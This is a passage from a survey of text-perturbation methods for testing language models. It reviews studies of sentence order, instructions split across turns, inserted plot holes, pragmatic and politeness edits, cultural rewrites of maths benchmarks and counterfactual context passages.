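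*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) uses problems whose answers cannot depend on the order of their lines. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, then asks for G(F(3)). The model has to go from 3 to 7 and then from 7 to −2, ignoring the chain that starts from 5. Every line states a complete fact without pronouns or connectives, so a program can shuffle the lines without breaking any links between them, which is rarely possible in ordinary prose.

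Tao tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 problems, each presented in 50 orders. Tao measured how much each model's internal values differed between orders, relative to how much they varied between problems in the same order. This relative difference tended to be larger in more accurate models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three settings. The weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size.

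A model can therefore give the same answer in every order without ignoring order, so testers should compare answers instead of internal values. Tao cautions that the evidence is correlational. The prompts are also short, with 10 to 16 rules each, so they are weak evidence about fifty-page documents.

The order of separate items in a list can also affect a model's performance. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models several items with different labels in one input and varied the position of the items with the most common label. The gap between each model's best and worst order was at least 40 percentage points, and about 90 for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. Most models did best when these items came first, and over half did worst when they came in the middle. The experiment compared deliberately chosen orders, so a random shuffle would probably show a smaller effect.

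*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a 1997 finding that people also draw different conclusions when the same premises are reordered. In its own experiment, a majority of the language models made significantly fewer human-like errors when the premises were reversed. A tester who counts every changed answer as a failure would therefore count some improvements as failures.

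Reordering the sentences of a story can change the facts. "Anna lost her job. She sold the car." suggests that the job loss came first and led to the sale. "Anna sold the car. She lost her job." suggests the opposite, although the only other change is that the name and the pronoun swapped places.

### One instruction over several turns

None of the libraries offers an edit that splits an instruction across the messages of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) divides a complete instruction into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate,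 the target and the melting.

The experiment covered 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% with the full instruction and 65% with the split one. Laban and colleagues also report an average drop of 39%. A fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%, so the two figures were presumably averaged differently. Models could try again after each message, and a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so the lower score doesn't come from fewer chances.

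Splitting an instruction across a conversation also rewords it, and the rewording alone could lower scores. Laban and colleagues therefore included a version that gave all the pieces at once as a list. If a model succeeds with the original and the list but fails in the conversation, the rewording can't be the reason. The researchers attribute most of the drop in conversation scores to unreliability, measured as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Models tended to guess at missing details early, propose a full solution and then rely on it after new information arrived.

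Unlike the other edits, this one makes the model's own replies part of the text, so two models that receive the same pieces soon have different conversations. The user simulator, itself a language model, also chooses which piece comes next. In several hundred conversations checked by hand, the simulator and related components made errors in fewer than 5%, and these errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

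The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, and in every model from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the size of the drop may be out of date. Researchers can still test newer models with this method, because Laban and colleagues released their code and the split instructions.

### Changing a fact that later events depend on

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) comes closest to the salary example above. Its program inserts a contradiction, or plot hole, into a story that has none, and the model must detect it. Let *F* be the set of statements that are true in the story. The paper defines a statement φ in *F* as a continuity error if the other statements in *F* imply that φ is false.

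The program works in four main stages:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts, lists the facts established in the first and scores how much each one matters to the rest of the plot. The program keeps only moderately important facts.
2. The model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
3. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
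4. A language model checks whether the changed lines contradict the first act. The program keeps a story only if at least four of five answers say yes.

For example, if a story says early on that a witch has only one eye, the joined version might later have her close both eyes. The program drops minor facts because negating them may change nothing, and central facts because negating them may wreck the plot. This is a directional test, since the correct answer changes from "no plot hole" to "plot hole".

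At least three people then judged each edited story. They accepted 207 of about 300, or roughly 70%, even though a language model had already filtered the stories. A library that skipped this step would mislabel nearly one in three edited stories.

The main test set contains the 207 edited stories and 207 unedited ones, averaging 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 76% of them correctly, the same share as nine undergraduate English majors. A simpler program that compared sentences two at a time got 53%, close to guessing, and almost never located the contradiction. This suggests that readers need the surrounding story to recognise the contradictions, as they should for a long-context edit.

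A second set has stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, averaging 2,703. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 61%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer set contains only fairy tales, while the shorter one also includes myths, legends and historical fiction. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Discourse edits for testing scoring programs

Some of the most explicit discourse edits were written to test programs that score generated text. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 edit templates for 18 criteria that people use to judge such text. The criteria for summaries include coherence and referential clarity, which is whether a reader can tell what each "it" or "she" refers to. Each edit is meant to make a text worse on one criterion, and a good scoring program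 should lower its score as much as a human judge would. For many of the edits, the programs' scores did not match the human judgments.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) varies the severity of its edits. A language model introduces broken transitions, topic drift, contradictions or reversed causes into one, two or three sentences of a text. A rule-based edit replaces 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the sentences with material from unrelated documents.

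As a control, harmless paraphrases change as much text as the harmful edits at each level. This control could also help with long documents, because a tester who finds that broken transitions lower a score needs to know how much any edit of the same size would lower it. A library could reuse both sets of edits on benchmark passages, but an edit made to spoil a summary may also remove the answer to a question.

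### Why coverage is thin

Laban and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues, and Sai and colleagues all provide code or name a repository for it. Each project handles one kind of test, and none lets a tester edit an arbitrary document by giving the name of an edit and a seed, as perturber does. The other experiments in this section used edits built for their own studies. NL-Augmenter and TextFlint package some reusable discourse edits, mostly simple shuffles, repetitions and additions.

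Part of the reason is that the models Dhole and colleagues tested, such as RoBERTa, could read only about 512 tokens at a time, so nobody could have tested them on edited fifty-page documents. The workshop's sample code also follows a format called SentenceOperation, whose main function receives a single "sentence". Contributors could pass it a whole paragraph, but the format made sentence edits the obvious choice.

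Validation is a more lasting obstacle. At 250 words a minute, reading a 100,000-word document takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. With three readers per document, the minimum that Ahuja and colleagues used, 200 documents would take 4,000 hours. At the rate Moradi and Samwald managed for short texts, 200 would take little more than three hours. Ahuja and colleagues kept the stories in their main set under 1,200 words to limit the annotators' workload. In their set of longer stories, paid annotators checked only a third, and the lead author checked the rest.

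The number of pairs of sentences that might conflict also grows faster than the text. At 20 words per sentence, a story of 731 words has about 37 sentences and 666 pairs, while a document of 100,000 words has 5,000 sentences and nearly 12.5 million pairs.

A language model could do the checking, but it would need the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Ahuja and colleagues partly avoid this problem by telling the checking model which lines changed, which makes its task much easier than the tested model's.

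*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries of long documents in seven ways that were meant to preserve the facts. An automatic check found few contradictions for most of the rewrites but more for those that used negation. Some of these contradictions may be false alarms, and people would have to compare each negated statement with the source document to find out.

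Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using long documents unedited. *LongBench Pro* (2026) collects English and Chinese documents of about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Its tasks include finding contradictions, putting events in order and tracking how people and commitments change over a whole text. These tasks require the long-range reading that perturbation libraries leave out. However, the benchmark has no edited copies of its documents for comparison, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed because of the distance between two facts, the order of events or something else.

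## Edits to what a speaker means in context

Pragmatics concerns what people infer beyond the words of a sentence. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but at dinner it is a request. A pragmatic edit changes how a speaker conveys a meaning, or changes the situation so that the same words convey a different one. None of the six libraries compared earlier clearly offers such an edit, although TextFlint has a branch of edits labeled pragmatic.

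### The main phenomena and Grice's maxims

| Phenomenon | Example | What the listener understands |
|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Ben asks whether Anna sold her car. Cara says, "She came home by bus." | She probably did. |
| Indirect request | "It's cold in here," says a guest beside an open window. | Please close the window. |
| Presupposition | "Anna has stopped driving to work." | She used to drive to work. |
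| Politeness | "Would you mind moving your car?" instead of "Move your car." | The same request, made with more consideration |
| Irony | "Great timing," says Ben when the car breaks down on the way to his wedding. | The timing is terrible. |
| Reference to time or place | "Collect the car here tomorrow." | A place and date that depend on where and when the speaker says it |

A presupposition survives negation. Someone who says "Anna hasn't stopped driving to work" still takes for granted that she used to drive. An implicature is easier to cancel. Cara could add that Anna's car is only at the garage, and Cara's first answer would still be true.

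The philosopher H. Paul Grice explained implicature by assuming that speakers and listeners cooperate. He described four maxims of conversation:

- Quantity: say as much as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't lie or make claims without support.
- Relevance: keep to the subject.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers sometimes break a maxim openly, which linguists call flouting it, and expect the listener to work out why. In an example from Gui and colleagues, Mary tells Peter that the model in a paper isn't robust while the paper's author is standing behind her. Peter replies that it's a lovely day. His reply is deliberately irrelevant, and Mary can take it as a warning.

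### TextFlint's broken maxims

Gui and colleagues designed ten of TextFlint's 11 pragmatic edits to imitate a speaker breaking a conversational maxim. The other swaps names or regions to test for prejudice, for example by replacing two women's names with men's names.

| Maxim | TextFlint's edits |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Add a summary of a film or person in the text; repeat or delete sentences |
| Quality | Disturb the passage or the question in a reading test |
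| Relevance | Append irrelevant text; add a Twitter handle and a link; insert sentences; join separate texts |
| Manner | Add or remove punctuation; shuffle sentences |

It is reasonable to call these edits pragmatic. Repetitive text contains more than it needs to, and people who write to chatbots ramble and paste in links. Readers have to decide which parts matter to the writer's purpose, which is a pragmatic skill. The handle in "@Smith I love NLP." also adds a little context by giving the sentence an addressee.

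But none of these edits changes what the writer implies. Peter's remark implies something because he chose it and wants Mary to notice that it doesn't fit. A program that appends an irrelevant sentence has no such intention. A tester can check this by asking what the writer of "I love NLP" wants to convey, with and without the handle and link. The answer is the same, so the edit adds no implied meaning for a model to find or miss. Shuffling sentences may leave a reader unsure what happened first, but it doesn't imply anything either.

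Human ratings of these edits don't settle whether they change what the writer meant, because raters weren't asked about that. The plausibility scores cover whether a text is logical and appropriate in its context. In restaurant reviews, appending irrelevant text lowered the score from 4.08 to 4.05 out of 5, and adding a handle and link lowered it from 4.13 to 4.03. The drops would probably have been larger if readers had thought the writer was hinting at something. Irrelevant text lowered the score more in reading-comprehension passages, from 3.48 to 3.29.

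TextFlint's edits are therefore better described as tests of distraction. A model could pass all of them and still take every hint literally.

### Urgency, personas, filler and "please"

Other edits come closer to changing what a speaker means in context, because they change how the speaker comes across. The table shows five of them applied to the question "Who bought the car?" The correct answer is always Ben.

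| Edit | Result | What it does to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Um, so, who bought the car? | Adds text, with at most a trace of hesitation |
| Polite opening | Please answer the following question: Who bought the car? | Keeps the request and adds courtesy |
| Roundabout wording | I was wondering if you could tell me who bought the car. | Turns the question into an indirect request |
| Urgency | I'm desperate to find out. Who bought the car? | Adds a claim about the speaker's feelings |
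| Persona | You are a police officer. Who bought the car? | Adds an instruction about how to answer |

The urgency and persona edits change what the speaker conveys. The language model that evaluated perturber's versions of them often judged that the edits had changed the message, which Tran calls reasonable. A sympathetic reply to the urgent version would also be appropriate, and a tester shouldn't count it as an error if the reply still names Ben.

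Roundabout wording is the only edit in the table that changes how a speaker makes a request. perturber has an entry that rewrites a text in a wordier, more roundabout way, but Tran includes it because filler dilutes the important tokens. English speakers often use roundabout wording to be polite, so the entry may produce indirect requests by accident, but testers have no setting to produce them deliberately.

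### What polite and rude prompts do to accuracy

Several researchers have measured the effect of a polite or rude opening. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, ten times for each tone. The openings ranged from very polite, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", to very rude, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite openings and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

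The accuracy gap between very polite and very rude prompts almost vanished when Dobariya and Kumar tested GPT-4o on the 50 questions again in February 2026. In their longer study, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), the model scored 82.2% with very polite openings, 82.6% with very rude ones and 80.4% with no opening. The original difference was statistically significant, but the tests compared repeated runs on the same 50 questions, so they can't show that the difference would appear with other questions.

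The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and added flattering and threatening openings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs, and omits the milder polite and rude openings.

| Model | No opening | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
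| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

No tone was best for every model. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by about 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the most.

Other results are also mixed. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tests GPT, Gemini and Llama models and finds that neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and worse in five. Gemini was comparatively stable. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, a difference of about two questions, again over ten runs of 570 questions. The token counts differed more, averaging 1,366 for polite prompts and 1,199 for rude ones.

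Tone may not be the cause of the larger drops, because the flattering and threatening openings run to several sentences while the neutral version has no opening. A fair control would put neutral text of the same length before the question, such as a remark about the weather. Without it, a tester can't tell whether the threat or the extra words affected GPT-5-nano. Dobariya and Kumar suggested in 2025 that prompt length and unfamiliar wording might matter. The models in these studies are also no longer current.

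Any library could add these openings as fixed strings, with a seed to choose among them. The output would be repeatable, unlike that of perturber's urgency edit, which a language model writes. But this would still test added text. To test politeness itself, a library would reword the request, from "List the buyers" to "Could you list the buyers, please?", and check that the model supplies a list both times.

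### What a real pragmatic edit needs

A tester might want to replace "Please close the window" with "It's cold in here". Neither a thesaurus nor a parser can connect the two sentences, because they share no content words and have different structures. Whether they mean the same thing depends on the situation. A guest who says "It's cold in here" beside an open window is asking the host to close it, but a technician who says it while reading the thermometer in a cold store is reporting that the equipment works.

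A pragmatic edit therefore needs a context that favours one reading. It also needs an intention that readers can recover from that context, and human judges who say what they understood. The tester can then run two kinds of test:

- **Keep the intention and change the words.** In the guest's situation, the model should respond to "It's cold in here" as it would to "Please close the window". This is an invariance test.
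- **Keep the words and change the context.** At dinner, the right response to "Can you pass the salt?" is to pass it. If a physiotherapist asks a patient with an injured arm, "Yes, but it hurts" may be a good answer. This is a directional test.

Some changes of context don't affect what a speaker means. Arai and Ren (2026) point out in *DRInQ* that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request both indoors and outdoors.

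### A rewrite that lost the question

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) shows the risk of rewriting without context. The paper is about certifying that a classifier recognises a certain kind of question however a user words it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues worked partly with medical questions, which a chatbot might have to decline. They asked Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model, to rephrase each sentence five times.

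Most readers would take one user's question, "Where did my period go??", as worry about a missed menstrual period. Vicuna rephrased it as if the period were a lost object. One version was "I seem to have misplaced my period", and others were requests for help finding it. Casadio and colleagues list this under "Literal (not pragmatic) rephrasing".

Each change is defensible on its own, since people often ask where something went to say they have lost it. But a person can't mislay a period, so "where did it go" has to mean "why hasn't it come". The prompt contained only the sentence and an instruction to rephrase it. Not mentioning that the sentence came from a collection of medical questions may have made the mistake more likely.

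Another question was about the chances of dying in one's sleep, and one of Vicuna's versions used the phrase "kicking the bucket while snoozing". That version keeps the content but turns a sober question into a joke.

Automatic checks would probably have let many such errors through. Casadio and colleagues turned each sentence into a vector and kept a rephrasing if its vector was similar enough to the original's. Depending on the program that made the vectors, 91% to 93% of Vicuna's rephrasings of medical questions passed. But when two human annotators rated 50 rephrasings from the medical collection for similarity of meaning on a four-point scale, one gave 26% of them a low score of 1 or 2, and the other gave 30%. The low scores weren't due to grammar, since the annotators judged 100% and 94% of the same texts perfectly grammatical.

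People are not perfect judges either. Across all 290 edited pairs in the study, the two annotators' agreement on whether an edit had kept the correct label was only 0.29, where 1 is full agreement, so two readers are too few. Vicuna-13B is small and old by current standards, and a newer model might well have interpreted the question about the period correctly, but a tester would still need people to confirm that.

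### Keeping the words and changing the context

DRInQ comes closest to a true pragmatic edit in the recent literature. It keeps a question fixed and changes the situation. When a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop and do it. A panicked student who asks classmates the same question is admitting to not having finished.

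Arai and Ren built the items in five steps:

1. They chose 30 everyday questions by hand, and GPT-4o expanded them to 300.
2. For each question, a program selected purposes that a speaker might have, such as scolding or promising, from a list of 23.
3. GPT-4o wrote situations in which the question would serve that purpose, along with the remark it would imply. It could decline if the combination made no sense.
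4. Each item offers five possible meanings. The wrong ones are the question's default meaning and meanings that would be right in other situations, so a model can't find the answer from the question alone.
5. Five people chose a meaning for each item, and Arai and Ren kept the item only if at least four agreed.

This left 819 items. In an ordinary sample, the meaning GPT-4o assigned to an item matched the one people chose 81% of the time, so without human judges nearly one label in five would have been wrong.

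On 400 of the hardest items, people chose the agreed meaning 88% of the time. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, and GPT-5-nano scored 45%. The gap is probably wider than it would be on typical items, since Arai and Ren selected these 400 partly because models disagreed with annotators on them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. Prompts that asked for charitable or step-by-step interpretation raised GPT-5-nano's score from 41% to as much as 73%, but did little for larger models.

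The models often infer too much from a remark. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

A library could turn DRInQ into a transformation that swaps one situation for another and returns the new correct answer. It would work only for DRInQ's 300 questions, and not for an exam question such as "Which is a renewable resource?", which has no speaker whose purpose could change. Adding new situations would also be slow. People in Arai and Ren's study took an average of 2 minutes and 4 seconds to write each one, so 1,000 would take about 34 hours, and five judges would then have to read them all.

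### Benchmarks that already pair hints with meanings

Pragmatics benchmarks contain material for the other kind of test, which changes the words but keeps the intention the same. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) covers eight phenomena, including indirect speech, irony and implicature, with 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. The task is to identify what a speaker means or, for some items, to choose the ending that completes a joke or judge whether two sentences form a sensible story.

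The strongest of the eight models they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 93% in both languages. On dialogue from an English-language television comedy, it beat the average of ten native speakers on humour (78% against 66%), irony (95% against 85%) and broken maxims (87% against 79%). Small open models did far worse. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51% in English and 36% in Chinese.

In the researcher-written items in PILAPS, literal readings made up 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese, whereas in DRInQ the models read too much into what was said. The difference may come from the tests, because most of DRInQ's wrong options are other implied meanings, while many PILAPS items include a literal reading as a wrong option. A library that tested only hints would miss the overreading.

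Some of these items would be easy to turn into transformations. The benchmark has 718 items per language in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly, as Cara did with "She came home by bus". A tester could replace the indirect reply with a plain "yes" or "no" and compare the model's answers. For indirect speech, the correct option already states what the speaker means, so it could replace the hint once its grammar is adjusted. Jokes can't be replaced with a direct version in this way, because explaining a joke removes the humor.

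Adapting the items to another language takes more work. Cao and colleagues adapted most of the English items to Chinese with language models, and then people checked and revised the results. They dropped five jokes because the puns didn't work in Chinese.

Other collections could supply more pairs. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes about 66,200 items on what a statement implies, which people and language models assembled from existing collections. Models trained on written reasoning about these implications recovered them 11.12% better than models trained on labels alone. *PRiME* (2025) applies implicature and presupposition tasks to texts about mental health, with about 1,400 items in each of three datasets. The smaller of the 12 models it evaluates performed poorly. Such items would be useful for testing counselling chatbots, but specialists would need to check any edits.

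### Pragmatic edits that a program could make

A few pragmatic edits may not need a language model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes existing test sets that use triggers, the words or constructions that carry a presupposition. "Stopped" is a trigger because it takes an earlier habit for granted. A rule could state that assumption openly by turning "Anna has stopped driving to work" into "Anna used to drive to work, and now she doesn't". The rule would need a different pattern for each trigger and would have to skip sentences such as "Anna stopped to buy milk".

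The word "some" usually suggests "not all", but only if the speaker knows the full facts. One of the test sets in the same paper checks whether models take this into account. A template could produce the contrast:

- *Anna checked all five cars. She says that some of them are damaged.*
- *Anna checked two of the five cars. She says that some of them are damaged.*

The first version suggests that at least one car is undamaged. In the second, Anna may not know whether the other three are damaged. Only the number of cars she checked changes, so a fixed rule could make the edit and supply the new answer. People would still have to confirm that readers draw the inference in the first case but not in the second.

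References to time are the simplest case. If a message is dated 4 May, a program can replace "tomorrow" with "on 5 May" and keep the meaning. The date edit in perturber changes only how a date is written, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which day the speaker means.

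## Edits that need knowledge of the world

A program can replace "tomorrow" using only the date of the message, but replacing "Paris" with "the City of Light" requires a fact from outside the text. Several libraries can edit names, places, numbers and units, but most of these edits use replacements from a list, and a model needs little knowledge of the world to handle the result.

### Free swaps, equivalence swaps and fact changes

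These edits differ in what a tester has to know to find the correct answer afterwards.

| Kind | Original | After the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free swap | Anna has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have? | Maria has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have? | 7 both times |
| Equivalence swap | Anna ran 10 km and Ben ran 5 miles. Who ran further? | Anna ran 6.2 miles and Ben ran 5 miles. Who ran further? | Anna both times |
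| Fact change | Anna comes from Lyon. Which currency does her home country use? | Anna comes from Geneva. Which currency does her home country use? | the euro, then the Swiss franc |

A library can safely replace a name with any other name only if the text doesn't depend on facts about the person. For example, it can replace Anna with Maria in an arithmetic word problem, but not Napoleon with Maria in a question about Waterloo.

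An equivalence swap doesn't always test the model's knowledge, because the model receives only the edited text. If "Anna moved to Paris" becomes "Anna moved to the City of Light", the question "Who moved?" is as easy as before. "Did Anna move to France?" is harder, since the model has to connect the nickname with the city. In the running example, the swap even makes the question easier by removing the need to convert miles to kilometres.

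### When Paris becomes Lyon

Suppose a program swaps one city for another and turns "The capital of France is Paris" into "The capital of France is Lyon". The effect depends on the task:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| List the place names. | France, Paris | France, Lyon |
| Is the sentence true? | yes | no |
| What is the capital according to the text? | Paris | Lyon |
| What is the capital in reality? | Paris | Paris |

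Replacing "Paris" with another city in "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't change the labels for a program that finds names, but it makes the sentence false for a program that checks facts. If the tester then asks "What is the capital of France?", it's unclear whether the question is about the text or the world. A model that answers "Paris" may have ignored the text or noticed the error.

### What the library entries do

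The table sorts the main entries. The examples come from Dhole and colleagues and Gui and colleagues, except for CheckList's.

| Entry | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| NL-Augmenter, people | Andrew → Nathaniel | free swap |
| NL-Augmenter, cities | Dallas → Viera West | free swap for finding names, otherwise a fact change |
| NL-Augmenter, dates | December → Dec | new format only |
| NL-Augmenter, states and countries | CA → California | equivalence swap |
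| NL-Augmenter, units | 100 pounds → 1600 ounces | equivalence swap |
| NL-Augmenter, money | 10 → 1,453.19 yen | equivalence swap at one exchange rate |
| NL-Augmenter, broader or narrower nouns | spoon → cutlery | neither equivalent nor free |
| NL-Augmenter, noun definitions | pizzas → pizzas (Italian dish of flattened bread and toppings) | adds a fact |
| NL-Augmenter, random numbers | 333 → 789 | fact change without a new answer |
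| TextFlint, numbers | 3 sisters → 2 sisters | fact change without a new answer |
| TextFlint, films and people | one title or name for another | free swap |
| CheckList, names and places | Cuba → Canada | free swap in a sentiment test |

Nearly all of these edits are table look-ups. The program finds a word in a list and replaces it with another from the same list, or with the entry beside it. Even the unit converter needs only a short table of factors. NL-Augmenter tags 33 entries as based on external knowledge, but the tag describes where the program gets its material, not what the model under test needs to know.

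Dhole and colleagues list Wikidata, a public database of facts, among CheckList's resources, but CheckList's edits to names and places use it only as a list of names. The list is also narrow. One contributor to NL-Augmenter compared it with a collection of 42,812 names from 141 countries. Of the names in both, 34.0% were popular in the United States and 0.4% came from India. Using the wider collection makes the test fairer, but it still doesn't test knowledge of the world.

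Several of the documented examples go wrong because the program lacks knowledge of the world. NL-Augmenter's colour edit turns "3 apples, 1 orange, and 4 bananas" into "3 apples, 1 misty rose, and 4 bananas", which changes the answer to a question about the number of fruits. TextFlint's lists of films and people contain ordinary phrases such as "go home", which led to ungrammatical replacements. The unit converter would need a way to determine whether "100 pounds" is a weight or a sum of money.

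The entry for broader and narrower nouns can replace a noun with either kind. Changing "Anna bought a spoon" to "Anna bought cutlery" keeps the sentence true but loses a detail. The reverse change may make the sentence false, because Anna may have bought only forks.

Edits that add facts can also give away the answer to a question. One NL-Augmenter entry looks up a country in GeoNames, a database of places, and appends its capital, neighbours or continent. If the text is "What is the capital of France?", it could add "Paris".

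Some of these edits caused large drops in TextFlint's experiments. Changing number words in pairs of sentences cut the average accuracy of eight models on an inference task from 86.00% to 50.60%. Spelling out acronyms cut the average score of name-finding services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft from 70.50 to 54.51. These systems date from 2021 or earlier. The drops are better evidence of poor reading than of missing facts, because the numbers to compare are in the text, and a service can recognise "University of Science and Technology of China" as a name without knowing that people shorten it to USTC.

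### Maths problems rewritten for other countries

Larger studies have rewritten whole benchmarks with new names, foods and places. Two of these studies used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Its test set has 1,319 questions, most of them about American life.

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, adapted the questions to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They worked in four steps:

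1. GPT-4o marked the cultural items in each question, such as names, foods and sports, and replaced them with placeholders. The items belonged to 54 types, and 121 questions had none, which left 1,198.
2. The researchers filled a dictionary for each country by searching websites by hand.
3. They recorded which placeholder stood for which item, so that a person kept the same name throughout a question.
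4. A script filled in the placeholders and left the numbers unchanged.

Two people checked step 1 on 130 questions and found that GPT-4o had marked every item correctly in 73.8% and 79.2% of them. A single missed item can make a question inconsistent, so the team corrected the whole set in several rounds.

The 14 models' accuracy fell by between 0.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 5.9% (Llama 3.1 8B). If these are percentage points, that is about 4 and 71 of the 1,198 questions. Familiarity with the region sometimes helped. For example, Mistral Saba, trained on data from the Middle East and South Asia, did better on the Pakistani version than some larger models.

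It is less clear whether culture explains the drops. In one question, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars in eight boxes. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 "Sai bhaji", and the question asks how many are in a box. Sai bhaji is a dish of stewed greens and lentils, which is not normally counted by the piece. A wrong answer could come from this odd wording or from the extra tokens in the longer names. Currency errors made up only 4.0% of the failures that Karim and colleagues analysed, against 54.7% for mathematical reasoning and 34.5% for calculation. Models probably make many of the same mistakes with the original questions.

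Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, used a similar method to make Indian, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and combined African versions of all 1,319 questions. They tested six open models with five kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average drop, 13 points on the African version. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on three of the versions than on the original, gaining 1.3 points on the Chinese one.

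In their worked example, Jim watches TV for 2 hours and reads for half as long, 3 times a week, so his total over 4 weeks is (2 + 1) × 3 × 4 = 36 hours. Mixtral 8x7B answered the original question correctly. In the five other versions, Jim became Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, and every reply left out the "3 times a week". It is odd that five different names led to the same omission. The example includes only the original wording, so a reader can't rule out that the rewriting dropped the phrase, although three annotators checked every question.

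Both studies compare rewritten questions with originals that models may have seen in training, which Karim and colleagues acknowledge is likely. A model could do worse on the new versions because it can no longer rely on memory. A version that swapped American names for other American names would help to separate this effect from that of the cultural change.

### Changing the currency but not the amounts

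Tomar and colleagues told the rewriting model to change names, currencies and units, but added "Do not change the values." This works for many problems. If Anna buys 4 coffees at 3 dollars each, she pays 12 dollars, and at 3 yen each she pays 12 yen. But the question becomes less realistic, because no café sells coffee for 3 yen.

NL-Augmenter's money edit converts the amounts instead. In its example, 10 becomes 1,453.19 yen. At that rate, each coffee costs 435.96 yen and four cost 1,743.84 yen. The price is plausible apart from the fractions of a yen, but the multiplication is much harder and the original answer key is now wrong. A lower score might come from the harder arithmetic rather than the change of currency.

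Units can break a problem completely:

- *Anna cuts a 6-foot board into 6-inch pieces. How many does she get?* A foot has 12 inches, so the answer is 72 ÷ 6 = 12.
- *Anna cuts a 6-metre board into 6-centimetre pieces. How many does she get?* A metre has 100 centimetres, so the answer is 600 ÷ 6 = 100.

Every number in the question stayed the same, but answering it requires a fact that isn't in the question. Questions about quarters and dimes have the same difficulty, because the solver must know what each American coin is worth.

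### Passages that contradict known facts

Other researchers deliberately change the facts to test whether a model relies on the text it is given or on what it learned in training. *TokenMem* (2026), which describes a method for giving a model new information without retraining it, starts from multiple-choice questions. For each question, a language model writes a passage of 150 to 200 words supporting one of the wrong options. The passage must keep the structure and style of a correct one and alter only the key claims. The resulting dataset has 2,745 school science questions and 1,146 medical ones.

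With this design, the tester doesn't have to work out a new answer, because they choose the wrong option first and then have the evidence written to fit it. But a model that follows a false medical passage counts as correct, while one that keeps to the accepted treatment fails, even though many users would prefer the accepted treatment. The instructions therefore have to state clearly that the passage takes priority.

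*LastingBench* (2025) uses similar rewriting to protect benchmarks whose contents models have memorised. It finds the part of a passage that a question depends on, writes several versions that conflict with the model's knowledge and keeps one. For a question *q* and a rewritten passage *C*, the score is

PPL(*q*) − PPL(*q* | *C*)

where PPL (perplexity) is a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. *LastingBench* keeps the passage with the highest score and treats it as the strongest contradiction. However, PPL(*q*) is the same for every candidate, so this rule picks the passage that makes the question least surprising. That could simply mean that the passage suits the question.

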